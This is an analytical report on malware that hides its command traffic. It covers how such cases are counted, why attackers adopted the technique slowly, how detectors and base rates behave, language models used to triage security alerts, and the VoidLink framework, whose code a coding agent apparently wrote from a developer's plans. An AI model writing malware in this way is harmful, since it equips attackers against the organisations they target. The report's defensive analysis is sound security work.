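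CUING's breakdown by carrier, which Mazurczyk's slides also show, suggests there may have been few cases. The shares are 40.6% for digital images, 31.3% for network traffic and 28.1% for file structure. The smallest collection that produces those figures has 32 cases, divided into 13, 10 and 9, though a multiple of 32 would also work. If the yearly chart rests on the same 32 cases, each case is worth about three percentage points and a bar of six cases would nearly reach the top of the axis, so a few extra discoveries in one year would look like a surge.

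CUING also did not exist for the first half of the period. Its members must have collected the 2011 to 2015 cases from old reports, but from mid-2016 they could record new ones as they appeared. People tend to find more of something when they are watching for it, so some of the rise may come from the founding of CUING.

Apart from academic demonstrations, Mazurczyk and Caviglione's earlier list contains five programs discovered in 2011, one in 2012, two in 2013 and five in 2014. The number doesn't rise steadily, but 13 programs are too few to show a trend in either direction, and the list covers only what the two researchers considered the most popular and recent examples.

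SIMARGL, Mazurczyk and Caviglione all add that the amount is heavily underestimated, because security experts often fail to recognise or correctly classify the techniques. They are probably right about the total, but the missed cases make the trend less certain. If experts got better at recognising hidden data between 2011 and 2019, the recorded number would have risen even if malware authors had changed nothing.

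### Cases, samples and campaigns

The total for a single operation can vary widely depending on what is counted. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security uncovered GhostPoster, a campaign that hid malicious code in the logo files of Firefox browser add-ons. The Hacker News' *GhostPoster Malware Found in 17 Firefox Add-ons with 50,000+ Downloads* (2025) reports that the oldest add-on had been available since October 2024. A catalogue could list GhostPoster as one campaign, 17 malicious programs or more than 50,000 downloads.

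Most academic catalogues count cases. Strachanski and colleagues counted 106 in 2024, more than three times the 32 that CUING's percentages imply. Much of the difference may come from four more years of discoveries and a broad search that covered sound, video, text and network traffic as well as images. The 106 cases draw on 133 reports, about 1.25 per case, so most probably have only one published account. Caviglione also adds new attacks to a public list called Steg-in-the-Wild as they come to light, but lists like this can only grow, whatever happens to the yearly rate of new cases.

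Security companies more often count samples, which are individual malicious files. In August 2022, the article *Stegomalware* by the company Cyble reported a surge, with over 1,800 samples based on image steganography in 90 days. That is 17 times as many as Strachanski and colleagues' cases from all years. The figures don't conflict, because an attacker can produce many slightly different copies of one program, and each copy counts as a new sample. Cyble named only six prominent kinds of malware among these samples, and two of them, web shells and hacking tools, are broad categories.

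Cyble's figure also has no baseline. It covers ninety days, shown as three monthly bars, which is a short period for identifying a surge. The company did not say how many malicious files of all kinds appeared in the same months. Its samples came from VirusTotal, where people submit files they already find suspicious.

MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue has grown far more slowly. Y-Security's *T1001.002 Steganography* (2020), an older copy of MITRE's page on steganography in C2 traffic, lists 11 groups, programs and campaigns. Despite its 2020 label, the copy dates from September 2021 or later, because it cites a web page that MITRE's editors consulted that month. MITRE's October 2025 version lists 13. Two additions in roughly four years suggest that use of the technique has grown little, or that MITRE has made little effort to keep the page complete.

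The count also depends on definitions. One of the 11 entries in the older copy is SUNBURST, the malware that attackers slipped into a widely used network management product in 2020. Its messages imitated the data files that programs ordinarily exchange. MITRE's editors filed this under steganography, but SUNBURST would also fit on their separate page for malware that impersonates legitimate traffic. Caviglione finds the usual definition of stegomalware too narrow and a little ambiguous. A wider definition would give a higher count from the same evidence.

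### The newest figures

In May 2026, Jacob Malimban, an analyst at the email security company Cofense, reported in *Steganography Secrets* that email campaigns using image steganography had peaked in 2024 and stayed at a similar level throughout 2025. ANY.RUN, which sells a malware analysis service, also noticed an increase at about the time of the peak and said steganography had not been a "go-to method" for attackers until then.

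Cofense started to track the technique separately only in 2023, so the rise to 2024 may partly reflect new record-keeping. That explains the levelling-off less well. The levelling-off is also somewhat more believable because Cofense sells protection, and a growing threat would make better advertising. But Malimban gives percentages without the number of campaigns, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the plateau is at dozens or thousands.

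The campaigns used hidden data to deliver malware, as Lurk and Stegoloader did, but they don't show how the malware communicated afterwards. The same is true of Cyble's samples and GhostPoster's logo files. There is no yearly count of any quality for hidden C2 traffic in the narrower sense, and the growth that companies report in "steganography" may be almost entirely growth in hidden delivery.

### Kaspersky's forecast of 2017

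In 2017 the security company Kaspersky warned that the use of steganography in malware was a "new, worrying trend". Its researchers had seen it in at least three spying operations in recent months. They had also found it in updated versions of criminal programs, including Zerp, ZeusVM, Kins and Triton, most of which targeted financial organisations and their customers. The company thought the criminals' interest "could be a sign of the upcoming mass adoption" of steganography in malware.

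Criminals' interest began earlier than the announcement implied. According to Caviglione's talk, KINS surfaced in 2013 and ZeusVM in 2014. Both derive from Zeus, so these two of the four named programs are weaker evidence of a general trend than two unrelated programs would be.

The company's researchers differed in tone. In the announcement, Alexey Shulmin said that the security industry had not yet found a way to reliably detect data stolen this way, and that the goal was to draw the industry's attention to the problem. His colleague Krylova was calmer in Dark Reading's *Steganography Use on the Rise Among Cyber Espionage, Cybercrime Groups*, agreeing that the trend had been growing for several years but saying that various security products could detect steganography with mathematical and statistical methods.

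Nine years later, the public record does not show mass adoption. Strachanski and colleagues' 106 cases cover all the years up to 2024. ANY.RUN still regarded the technique as a minority choice shortly before Cofense's figures levelled off, and Malimban describes its users as more sophisticated than average and less likely to send attacks in bulk. Kaspersky was right that steganography would not remain a tool of spies. In the campaigns Cofense recorded, it delivered more than 15 families of malware, including some that any criminal can easily obtain. Kaspersky had also hedged its forecast with "could". Because hidden data is hard to count, nobody can rule out that much more of it exists.

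Others expected rapid growth both before and after Kaspersky did. *Development Trends in Steganography* (2012) called it highly probable that a "whole new breed of malware" was emerging. In 2014, Wendzel and colleagues predicted increasing use. *Stegomalware*, the 2021 survey of malware that hides in images, concluded that such attacks would keep growing, and in 2022 Cyble expected more malware families to follow. Some kind of growth did follow most of these forecasts, but none included a number or date that would let anyone check it.

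The more specific predictions have been less accurate. In 2014 Wendzel and colleagues described ways to hide data in Skype calls, in BitTorrent file-sharing and in SCTP, a newer transport protocol, and expected such research to lead to more sophisticated malware. Cabaj and colleagues listed the same three as future possibilities in 2018, and Mazurczyk did so again in December 2020. Both also expected malware authors to move to better algorithms for hiding data in images, and named two, one from 2001 and one from 2010. Mazurczyk still presented the older one as a future development in 2020, so malware authors had apparently ignored it for 19 years.

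### Why uptake was slow, and sometimes fast

Publishing a technique clearly isn't enough to make it spread. From September 1997, anyone could download code for hiding commands in DNS look-ups, and Pearson's program followed within months. Pearson intended it for reaching an office network from home, but pointed out that somebody could turn it into a Trojan. Nobody seems to have caught attackers doing so in the next 13 years. The long delay is a problem for the view that design work was the main obstacle, because much of that work was already done and free to copy.

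Having many tools available did not lead to quick adoption either. By February 2012 the largest commercial database of steganography programs contained 1,025, according to *Development Trends in Steganography*, yet Mazurczyk and Caviglione's list for 2011 to 2014 has only nine real malware programs that hid data in files. Most of the 1,025 programs were probably meant for people who wanted to hide a message by hand. Invoke-PSImage, by contrast, produced what an attacker needed, a picture containing a script that Windows could run. Attackers adopted it within a week, which suggests that a tool spreads fast when it fits into an attack without further work.

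Malware authors rarely cite their sources, so it is hard to show that they copy from published reports. TFN is a plausible case of copying. It used the channel that *Phrack* had described three years earlier, and Dittrich referred readers to the *Phrack* article for advice on defence. But he did not say that TFN's author, known as Mixter, had learned the idea there. Alhambra and daemon9 knew of an independent discovery, so Mixter could have made another.

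Shared code is easier to trace. Ten weeks after the date on his TFN analysis, Dittrich completed *The "stacheldraht" distributed denial of service attack tool* (1999), which analyzes a program built from TFN's source code. ZeusVM and KINS both descended from Zeus. In the campaigns Malimban studied, three malware families (Remcos, Agent Tesla and XWorm) accounted for 66% of the total, and most campaigns hid the same type of small loading program in the image. When many attackers seem to have adopted a technique, they may therefore be using the work of a few developers.

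This fits Cabaj and colleagues' expectation that kits would spread a technique cheaply, and it would explain why uptake is so uneven. It would also make the number of campaigns a poor measure of how many people know how to design a hidden channel.

Attackers may also have had little reason to bother. In February 2000, in a mailing-list discussion about getting data past firewalls, Ranum (2000) called tunnelling over DNS "silly", because most firewalls had a "huge gaping hole called SSL", the encryption then used for secure websites. He knew that odder routes could work. While writing a firewall toolkit some years earlier, he had sent network traffic through a firewall as a series of emails, and the result was a usable but very slow connection. A columnist for USENIX, an association of computer professionals, made a similar point about pings: people could already tunnel out through a firewall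 using ordinary web traffic, so why worry about ICMP? (The columnist's answer was that attackers had used it anyway.)

Later evidence mostly supports Ranum. Cabaj and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that over a third of malware already used encrypted web connections. ANY.RUN attributes the slow uptake of hidden images to simpler ways of delivering malware having been effective enough. That explanation fits the 14-year gap for DNS better than a shortage of skill or code does. It does not fit TFN, whose author chose pings when web traffic passed through firewalls at least as easily, so individual taste or convenience must also play a part.

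If attackers do only as much as they have to, they should change their methods when defenders force them to, and change as little as possible. Malimban describes such a case. In 2023 and 2024, attackers kept many of their doctored pictures on a Brazilian image-hosting site, which appears in 40% of the campaigns Cofense recorded. Security companies began to mark the site as malicious, and in 2025 the attackers moved to other hosts, such as the Internet Archive, but continued to hide malware in pictures.

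Malimban suggests that the campaigns may have stopped increasing because attackers now prefer to abuse legitimate remote-access tools, which let technicians control an employee's computer from elsewhere. If he is right, some attackers have found it easier to use a program that companies already trust than to hide a malicious one. But the popularity of Remcos in the same campaigns is evidence against this explanation.

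## How do defenders find hidden traffic?

Defenders often discover hidden channels by accident, while investigating an apparently unrelated oddity or taking a malicious program apart, according to the survey *Trends and Challenges in Network Covert Channels Countermeasures* (2021). Dietrich and colleagues found Feederbot this way. A deliberate search is harder because the defender doesn't know where the attacker has put the data, and there may be very little of it.

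Researchers call anyone or anything that guards against hidden messages a warden. The name comes from a puzzle by G. J. Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape in messages that the prison warden can read. A passive warden only inspects a copy of the traffic. An active warden can also change, delay or discard traffic, so it can harm legitimate traffic too.

### What a network monitor can observe

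The simplest check compares traffic with static signatures, such as byte sequences or server addresses from known malware. It raises few false alarms, because harmless traffic seldom matches. But Ruffing, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels*, note that signatures can be very accurate for known tools but ineffective against tools nobody has analysed.

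Encryption also prevents defenders from reading most of the bytes. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) describes devices that companies install to decrypt some of their web traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This reduces employees' privacy, since the device can read whatever passes through it, including passwords and personal messages.

Defenders use statistical tests to find traffic that differs from normal traffic. Most domain names resemble ordinary language, for example, so a series of look-ups of names with an unusual mix of letters and digits may contain encoded data. Other tests measure how much data goes to one domain, or how the pauses between packets vary. One header field of IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, took only three values in recordings of real traffic, so a fourth would stand out.

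These tests don't require decryption, but they need enough traffic to distinguish a pattern from chance. The survey cites a timing test that had to process more than 2,000 values in up to 400 rounds of calculation, which is a lot of computation for one suspicious stream on a network that carries thousands.

Implants usually check for orders at intervals, which specialists call beaconing, and some monitoring tools look for this regular contact. A program called RITA scores how regular each computer's connections are and raises an alarm when they are very steady. It needs only the times and addresses of connections, so it works on encrypted traffic. Mail programs and software updaters also check in on a schedule, so somebody has to sort them from the implants.

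A machine-learning classifier can combine many of these clues. Developers give a training program examples of harmless and malicious traffic, and it finds the combination of sizes, timings and other features that best separates the two. If the classifier flags harmless traffic as malicious, an analyst may examine an employee's activity or cut off a computer that is working properly.

### Evidence from the infected machine

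A network monitor can record that a computer uploaded a file to Dropbox, but it usually can't tell which program did so. Security software on the computer can identify the program, so it can check whether a background program made the upload, which is one of MITRE's warning signs.

The survey also describes more experimental methods, which look for unexplained energy use, programs whose activity rises and falls together, or links between the contents of a computer's memory and the timing of its packets. Measuring energy use is appealing because it doesn't depend on the carrier, so one measurement might reveal several kinds of hidden channel.

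Monitoring software slows computers down, gives employers a detailed view of what their staff do, and has to run on every machine. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that spies target routers and similar devices, which typically lack this software. Many of these devices have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators may find few traces of an intruder even when they know where to look.

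### Breaking a channel without finding it

An active warden can disrupt hidden channels that nobody has detected. A normaliser resets unused header fields to their standard values, which erases anything an attacker has put there. Adding random delays disrupts timing channels, and padding packets to a fixed size removes information carried by their length. Some ordinary network equipment also rewrites headers, which destroys fragile channels as a side effect.

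This protection affects everyone's traffic. Random delays slow all the traffic that passes through, and voice calls tolerate very little delay. A network that resets a field loses that field's function. To clean the contents of web pages, a warden needs a separate tool for each kind of object, such as images, audio and video. It also has to interrupt the direct connection between the user and the website, which raises privacy problems.

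Blocking a protocol completely is the surest method but the least practical, because an organisation would have to give up all web traffic to guarantee that nobody hides data in it. Defenders can instead reduce a channel's capacity. In 1996 Kang, Moskowitz and Lee described the Network Pump, a device that passes data between parts of a network and sends acknowledgements back at partly random times. They designed it to limit leaks between systems with different security levels and did not expect it to eliminate them. A slowed channel can still carry a short command, such as one that activates a back door.

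If a normaliser erases a hidden command, the infected computer stays infected and the defender still doesn't know which one it is. For timing channels, the survey suggests that detecting them may be better than eliminating them, because detection can identify the compromised computers and the addresses they contact.

### Ten channels among ten million connections

Hidden traffic is rare, a problem that better detectors only partly solve. Suppose an organisation's computers make 10 million connections a day, of which 10 are hidden traffic. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the hidden connections and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand.

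Both figures sound excellent. The detector catches 9.9 of the 10 hidden connections on average, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,990, which is about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

An analyst therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of finding anything when checking an alarm. If each check takes five minutes, a day's alarms take more than 800 hours, which is a full day's work for about 100 people.

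Statisticians call the share of cases that are real before any test the base rate, and forgetting about it the base-rate fallacy. Here the base rate is one in a million. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a real alarm per day. The false positive rate matters much more:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
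|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.006% | 600 | 9.9 | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

*CORTEX* (2025) reports that security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems, often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research that put "false-positive rates" at nearly 99%, and industry estimates of 40% to 45%. The industry figures, at least, are the share of alerts that turned out to be false, which is different from the false positive rate in the table. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless connections can still produce alerts that are 99.9% false.

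### How well detectors do in tests

*Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining* (Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić, 2026) reports a study of data theft through DNS with numbers close to those in the example. The researchers took a day's look-ups from a Serbian national internet provider and added traffic from tools that send data out through DNS. Their detector was a neural network of a type also used for language, but it read domain names one character at a time. It first learned to fill in missing characters in names from the same log. The researchers then trained it on about 12 million look-ups labelled harmless or malicious, of which 0.3% were malicious.

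They tested the detector on 56,880 different names. They chose the alarm threshold on separate data, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and did not change it for the test. The detector caught 99.26% of the malicious names. At a looser threshold meant to give 1% false positives, it caught 99.79%, with an actual false positive rate of 0.86%.

The test contained 3,265 malicious names and 53,615 harmless ones. If the stricter threshold performed as intended, the detector raised about 3,241 real alarms and 54 false ones, so over 98% of its alarms were real. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, but with one hidden connection in a million, only about 0.1% of alarms would be real. The results differ only because malicious names made up nearly 6% of the test.

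Tomić and colleagues also counted each name once in the test, however often computers had looked it up. That is a fair way to measure whether the detector handles new names, but it doesn't predict how many alarms the detector would raise. In the training data, a single name could appear up to 10,000 times, so one mistake about a popular name could cause many false alarms.

Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) got much worse results for encrypted C2 traffic in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*. They studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that criminals and spies also use. They took 62 recordings of real infections, mostly from 2022, and extracted 17,577 connections encrypted with TLS, the standard method for secure websites. They labelled a connection as C2 if the recording's publisher had listed its destination address as malicious.

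The classifiers used packet sizes and timing, the regularity of contact, and the unencrypted details that two computers exchange when they set up a secure connection. The researchers put all the connections from each recording into either the training set or the test set, so that no classifier could train on part of an infection and be tested on the rest.

The best result was an F1 score of 0.878. F1 combines recall, the share of malicious items that a detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The score is less impressive than it may seem, because 55% of the connections were C2, so a detector that called everything malicious would have scored 0.711 on the same data.

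When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues set the false positive rate at 1%, one method caught 13.2% of the C2 connections, while the method with the best F1 score caught none. With the traffic in the earlier example, the first method would produce about one real alarm and 100,000 false ones per day. The researchers concluded that such classifiers are better for selecting traffic to check further than for blocking it automatically.

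They also measured how much leaked test data can inflate a detector's score. In one trial, they deliberately leaked information from the test data into the training by counting how often each connection fingerprint appeared in the whole collection. This raised the F1 score of one group of features by 0.28, while combining all the groups improved on the best single result by only 0.022.

The data had other problems. The 17,577 connections came from only 2,132 distinct pairs of computer and destination, and 4.2% of those pairs were C2. In 20 of the 62 recordings, no encrypted connection went to a listed address, so some of the traffic labelled harmless may have been C2 to unlisted servers. The harmless traffic also came from the same recordings of infected machines rather than from a normal office. The low detection rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for other networks, but it does show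 that an F1 score can be a poor guide to how well a detector works in daily use.

*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could detect Cobalt Strike traffic that imitates a popular website. The researchers drew on a collection of more than 120,000 Cobalt Strike implants to choose disguises that attackers had used. They recorded C2 traffic in a laboratory and compared it with simulated browsing and public recordings of ordinary traffic. They trained a separate classifier for each disguise, and the average F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.

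Malicious connections in the experiment had different durations from harmless ones, probably because the attacker's server and the victim were in the same virtual network, while the harmless traffic crossed the real internet. Two technical markers also differed because the victim ran Windows and the harmless recordings came from Linux computers. The researchers removed these features because a classifier could have scored well by detecting differences in the test setup rather than signs of malware.

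They then tried the method on recordings of five real attacks from 2023. It scored 0.99 on the attack whose disguise matched one in the training data, and did worse on the other four. Classifiers trained on those four recordings did better, but defenders rarely have a recording of an attack in advance.

### Combining evidence

Combining several imperfect detectors can reduce false alarms far more than using one alone. Suppose a second test catches 90% of hidden connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If analysts look only at connections flagged by both tests, the 10,000 false alarms fall to 100 and the 9.9 true alarms to 8.9. A third independent test with the same rates would leave one false alarm and eight true ones, so the three tests together would miss two of the ten hidden connections.

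Combining tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found that their two strongest classifiers nearly always misclassified the same connections, which is why combining them helped so little. In the pairs they tested, both classifiers were wrong on 14% to 17% of connections, and no way of combining their answers could correct those. A record of which program opened the connection would probably add more than another measurement of the same packets, since a connection can look odd on the network for reasons unrelated to the program.

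Analysts can also combine alarms from the same computer. Suppose the 10 million connections come from 5,000 computers that make 2,000 each. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a healthy computer raises about two false alarms a day. If one infected computer makes all 10 hidden connections, it raises about 12 alarms. Analysts who investigate only computers with at least 10 alarms would nearly always catch it, and would needlessly investigate a healthy computer about once every four days.

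That calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. But an unusual, harmless program can set off the same alarm all day on one machine. The improvement would then be smaller, but grouping would still help because an analyst could dismiss all of that program's alarms at once.

Some experiments support combining detection methods. *Covert Communication Detection (CoCoDe)* (Cabaj, 2022) describes a project for the US Air Force on hidden channels that spread their data over several connections. The team searched for recurring combinations of packet features and also used a machine-learned classifier, and got the best accuracy when they used both. But they tested on hiding methods they had programmed themselves, so the result may not carry over to malware.

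*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting data theft over I2P, a network that passes traffic through other users' computers to conceal who is communicating. The first stage identifies I2P traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.006%, or about 60 per million connections. The second stage is meant to distinguish data theft from web browsing within I2P. It caught 92.85% of the thefts but also flagged 12.57% of the legitimate browsing sessions.

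This detector only examines traffic that the first stage passes on. If it examined all traffic, the second figure would be unacceptable. A more serious weakness is that the study counted file transfers and file-sharing as theft, and these made up 67.8% of the I2P traffic. People also share files over I2P for their own purposes, and the detector would report this as theft.

### One countermeasure for each channel

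Most countermeasures work on only one kind of channel. The 2021 survey found that most studies proposed a defence for one channel without considering whether it would work on others. An attacker could therefore get around many of these defences by changing the protocol or slightly changing the hiding method. Wendzel and colleagues wrote in 2014 that each countermeasure affected only one or a few techniques, and that nobody had found a way to cover many at once with high accuracy.

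They hoped that countermeasures could target whole hiding patterns, but acknowledged that this approach was at an early stage. The survey suggested looking for more general signs, such as energy use, and designing protocols with fewer unused or ambiguous features where data could be hidden.

Ruffing and colleagues offer a partial solution, which compares successive look-ups under the same domain using a method that gives similar fingerprints to similar text. Legitimate look-ups under one domain tend to resemble one another, while those carrying encoded data vary more. The team trained a classifier on almost 275,000 look-ups from malware and tunnelling tools and about 179,000 legitimate ones. They report that it also detects modified malware and malware that was not in the training data.

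They also cite GraphTunnel, another DNS detector, whose developers reported a score of 99.37% on a dataset that was new to it. So detectors can generalise from one program to another. But these detectors examine only DNS and would miss data hidden in a photograph or a packet header. This limitation is less serious than it sounds because malware used DNS for tunnelling more than any other protocol between 2019 and 2024, according to research that Ruffing and colleagues cite.

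The quality of the test data is a bigger concern. According to *Domainator* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, work on detecting DNS tunnels had "barely" dealt with traffic from real malware. Its own detector dealt with such traffic and had a false positive rate of about 1.2%, which would mean 120,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example. Ruffing and colleagues report fewer false positives, but their legitimate look-ups come from a Serbian national provider's log, in a dataset that Tomić and colleagues also used. Good results in both studies are therefore weak evidence about networks in other countries, or about offices, whose computers may look up very different names.

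### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best-known measure of defenders' speed is dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. Kutscher reports that the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The figures come from investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations after break-ins. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

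Espionage intrusions went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. BRICKSTORM, a back door that spies install on network devices, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered the back door, the records of how the intruder got in had been gone for most of a year.

Dwell time ends at the first evidence of any kind, such as a ransom note, a call from the police or a suspicious login, so these numbers don't measure how long it takes to find a hidden channel. Many intruders also don't hide their traffic. The median of 122 days applied equally to North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities, and they had little need of a covert channel because they could log in as employees.

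The rise from 11 to 14 days may not mean that defenders became slower either. Mandiant (2026) attributes it to more cases in which intruders stayed for a long time, often on unmonitored devices. If a company investigates more espionage, its median rises even if it catches every type of intruder as quickly as before. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably include the best-hidden channels.

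### Language models as analysts

Because false alarms take up much of analysts' time, researchers have tried having language models check alerts first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a simulated company. The attack caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 were false alarms. For each alert, the model could search the company's security records before deciding whether to dismiss it or pass it to a human.

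The tests compared five common ways of organising the model's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest method, which made a few searches and then decided, did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

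Many of the errors occurred because the model tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it might have searched for the wrong thing. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

The researchers then divided the work among several copies of the model. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another carries out the searches, a third looks for weaknesses in the proposal, and a fourth makes the final decision or requests more evidence. The fourth may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough. This system, AIDA, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to humans, which works out at about 12 false alarms among the 1,022. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5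 9B, did almost as well in the same arrangement, so how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than the size of the model.

If AIDA performed equally well on the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example, it would cut them to just under 120, which a small team could check, and keep 9.6 of the 9.9 real alarms. But nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scans of a website for hidden pages and weaknesses, which leave obvious traces in the records. A connection to an ordinary cloud service may leave no traces the model could detect.

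*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on security investigations, some involving suspected data theft. Newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did much better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, so some of the errors that Tsegai and colleagues observed may be specific to GPT-4.1. The tests also differed in difficulty, because Jajodia and colleagues gave the models the relevant files, whereas in Tsegai and colleagues' test GPT-4.1 had to work out which records to search for.

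The format of the evidence also affects detection. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) describes a system in which a language model converts raw logs into warning signs, and a later step judges how these develop over time. On network logs of a simulated attack, the system's best version scored 31.5 percentage points higher on F1 than an earlier method based on language models.

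Even the newest general models have trouble with raw network traffic. In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined add-on tools for AI agents. Some of the tools secretly stole data or contacted an attacker while doing their normal job. The researchers gave recordings of the tools' traffic to leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which wrongly classified 26.5% to 34.4% of the harmless tools as malicious.

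The researchers got far better results from a tiny language model trained for this one task. Their system decrypts the traffic on the user's computer and turns it into a list of events, such as look-ups and web requests, which the model classifies. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.995 with a false positive rate of 0.8%, and scored between 0.949 and 0.982 on attack types absent from its training data.

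A false positive rate of 0.8% would still be far too high for checking every connection in a large organisation, but an agent runs tools much less often than such an organisation makes connections. The attacks were also easier to catch than a patient attacker's would be, because each malicious tool carried out its attack every time it ran. Yuan and colleagues left delayed and slow attacks for later research.

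## Have language models been used to build malware with hidden traffic?

Language models have helped build malware with hidden traffic in at least two documented cases. A coding agent wrote most of VoidLink, a malware framework that can disguise its traffic in several ways. A group that spies on the Indian government has used implants built with AI help that receive commands through services such as Google Sheets. Both cases used disguises that were already known. Many other reports of "AI-generated malware" describe programs that do nothing special to hide their traffic.

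### A framework that looked like a team's work

In December 2025, analysts at the security company Check Point noticed a small group of unfamiliar programs for Linux, the operating system that most cloud servers use. Many of the files still contained debugging information, which programmers usually remove before release, so the malware seemed unfinished. *Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, 13 January 2026) describes an implant, a C2 server, a web page for controlling them and 37 add-on modules for tasks such as stealing passwords and wiping logs.

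VoidLink could communicate over ordinary web connections, DNS look-ups and ICMP, the protocol that carries pings. It could disguise its requests and stolen files as image data, pieces of a web page or exchanges between an app and a website. A shared message format, VoidStream, handled encryption on every route. The code for another channel, in which infected machines would relay messages for each other, was incomplete.

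The analysts credited Chinese-affiliated developers with a "high level of technical expertise", citing their knowledge of several programming languages and operating system internals. They thought the framework might be a commercial product and knew of no real victims.

### What the leaked files contained

A week later, the analysts changed their explanation after finding source code, documentation and planning files in a folder the developer had left open to the public on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) explains why these files convinced them that AI had written almost all of the framework, probably for one person.

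Some of the files came from TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding agent that automatically saves parts of the instructions it receives. Others contained a detailed work plan in Chinese. The earliest, dated 27 November 2025, divided 20 weeks of work among three teams, each with its own programming language. The full set of plans covered more than 30 weeks and included rules for how the code should look. The recovered source code followed those rules so closely that the analysts had little doubt about where it came from.

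A test report dated 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is an average of about 12,600 lines a day from the date of the first plan, or 13 a minute over a 16-hour working day. The three teams probably existed only in the planning documents.

The analysts also gave the leaked specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE, and it produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This supports their account of how VoidLink's code was produced. But the test began with the finished specifications, so it could not show who came up with the design. The analysts did not report whether the rebuilt channels worked.

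The files are much weaker evidence of how much time AI saved. In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) presented VoidLink as a 30-week job for three teams that was finished in less than a week. But a model wrote the 30-week schedule, and nobody knows how long three human teams would have needed. The week also covers only the time to a first working version. The analysts still found unfinished parts in January, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, put the development time at about two months. Talos thought a small team would have struggled to build it even that quickly without AI.

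### What the developer supplied

The instructions referred the agent to a small existing codebase and a document on C2 architecture, which the analysts believe contained the basic design. The agent used these to write a plan and then rewrote all the code. The developer still had to test the code, fit the parts together and correct the specifications.

*Illuminating VoidLink*, published by Elastic Security Labs around March 2026, examines source code from a second leak. The code is for VoidLink's rootkit, the component that hides the malware from the infected machine's administrator. Elastic found at least four generations of the rootkit, for Linux systems released between 2014 and 2022. One part, which hides network connections from a standard administration tool, went through about ten versions, and comments in the code recorded approaches that had failed.

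The leak also included copies compiled for particular Linux systems, which suggests that somebody had tried them on real machines. Elastic's researchers concluded that a person set the requirements for VoidLink and tested it, while a model wrote first drafts and corrected them in response to errors.

Analysts disagree about how skilled this person was. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published on 16 January, four days before Check Point revealed the leak, suggests that an expert designed the framework and used AI for routine code. Check Point's March digest also credits the developer with deep security knowledge. Elastic's researchers thought that someone who understood the concepts but could not program at this level could now build such a rootkit with a model's help. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing saw signs of little human oversight because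 the finished implant still contained long status messages that professionals normally remove. However, a knowledgeable developer in a hurry could also have left them in.

### Victims of an earlier version

Talos reported the first known victims of VoidLink on 10 February 2026. A group it calls UAT-9921 had used the malware since September 2025, mainly against technology companies and some financial firms. Talos believes with medium confidence that the group has been active since 2019. The group did not seem to use AI tools during the break-ins themselves.

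September is more than two months before the first leaked plan. Talos explained the gap by saying the plan was for version 2.0, while the malware it had seen in attacks was still version 1.0. If that is right, the developer did not go from an idea to working malware in a week. The starting codebase may have been version 1.0, though nobody has shown this.

This also limits what we can conclude about AI from the victims. The leaked plans document how a model wrote version 2.0, but not how version 1.0 was written. The best evidence of AI authorship may therefore concern a different program from the best evidence of use in attacks.

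Talos could not rule out that the attacks were authorised exercises, in which an organisation pays specialists to test its defences. VoidLink records what each operator does and offers view-only accounts. Few criminal tools include these features, but both would be useful to a company that had to answer to lawyers.

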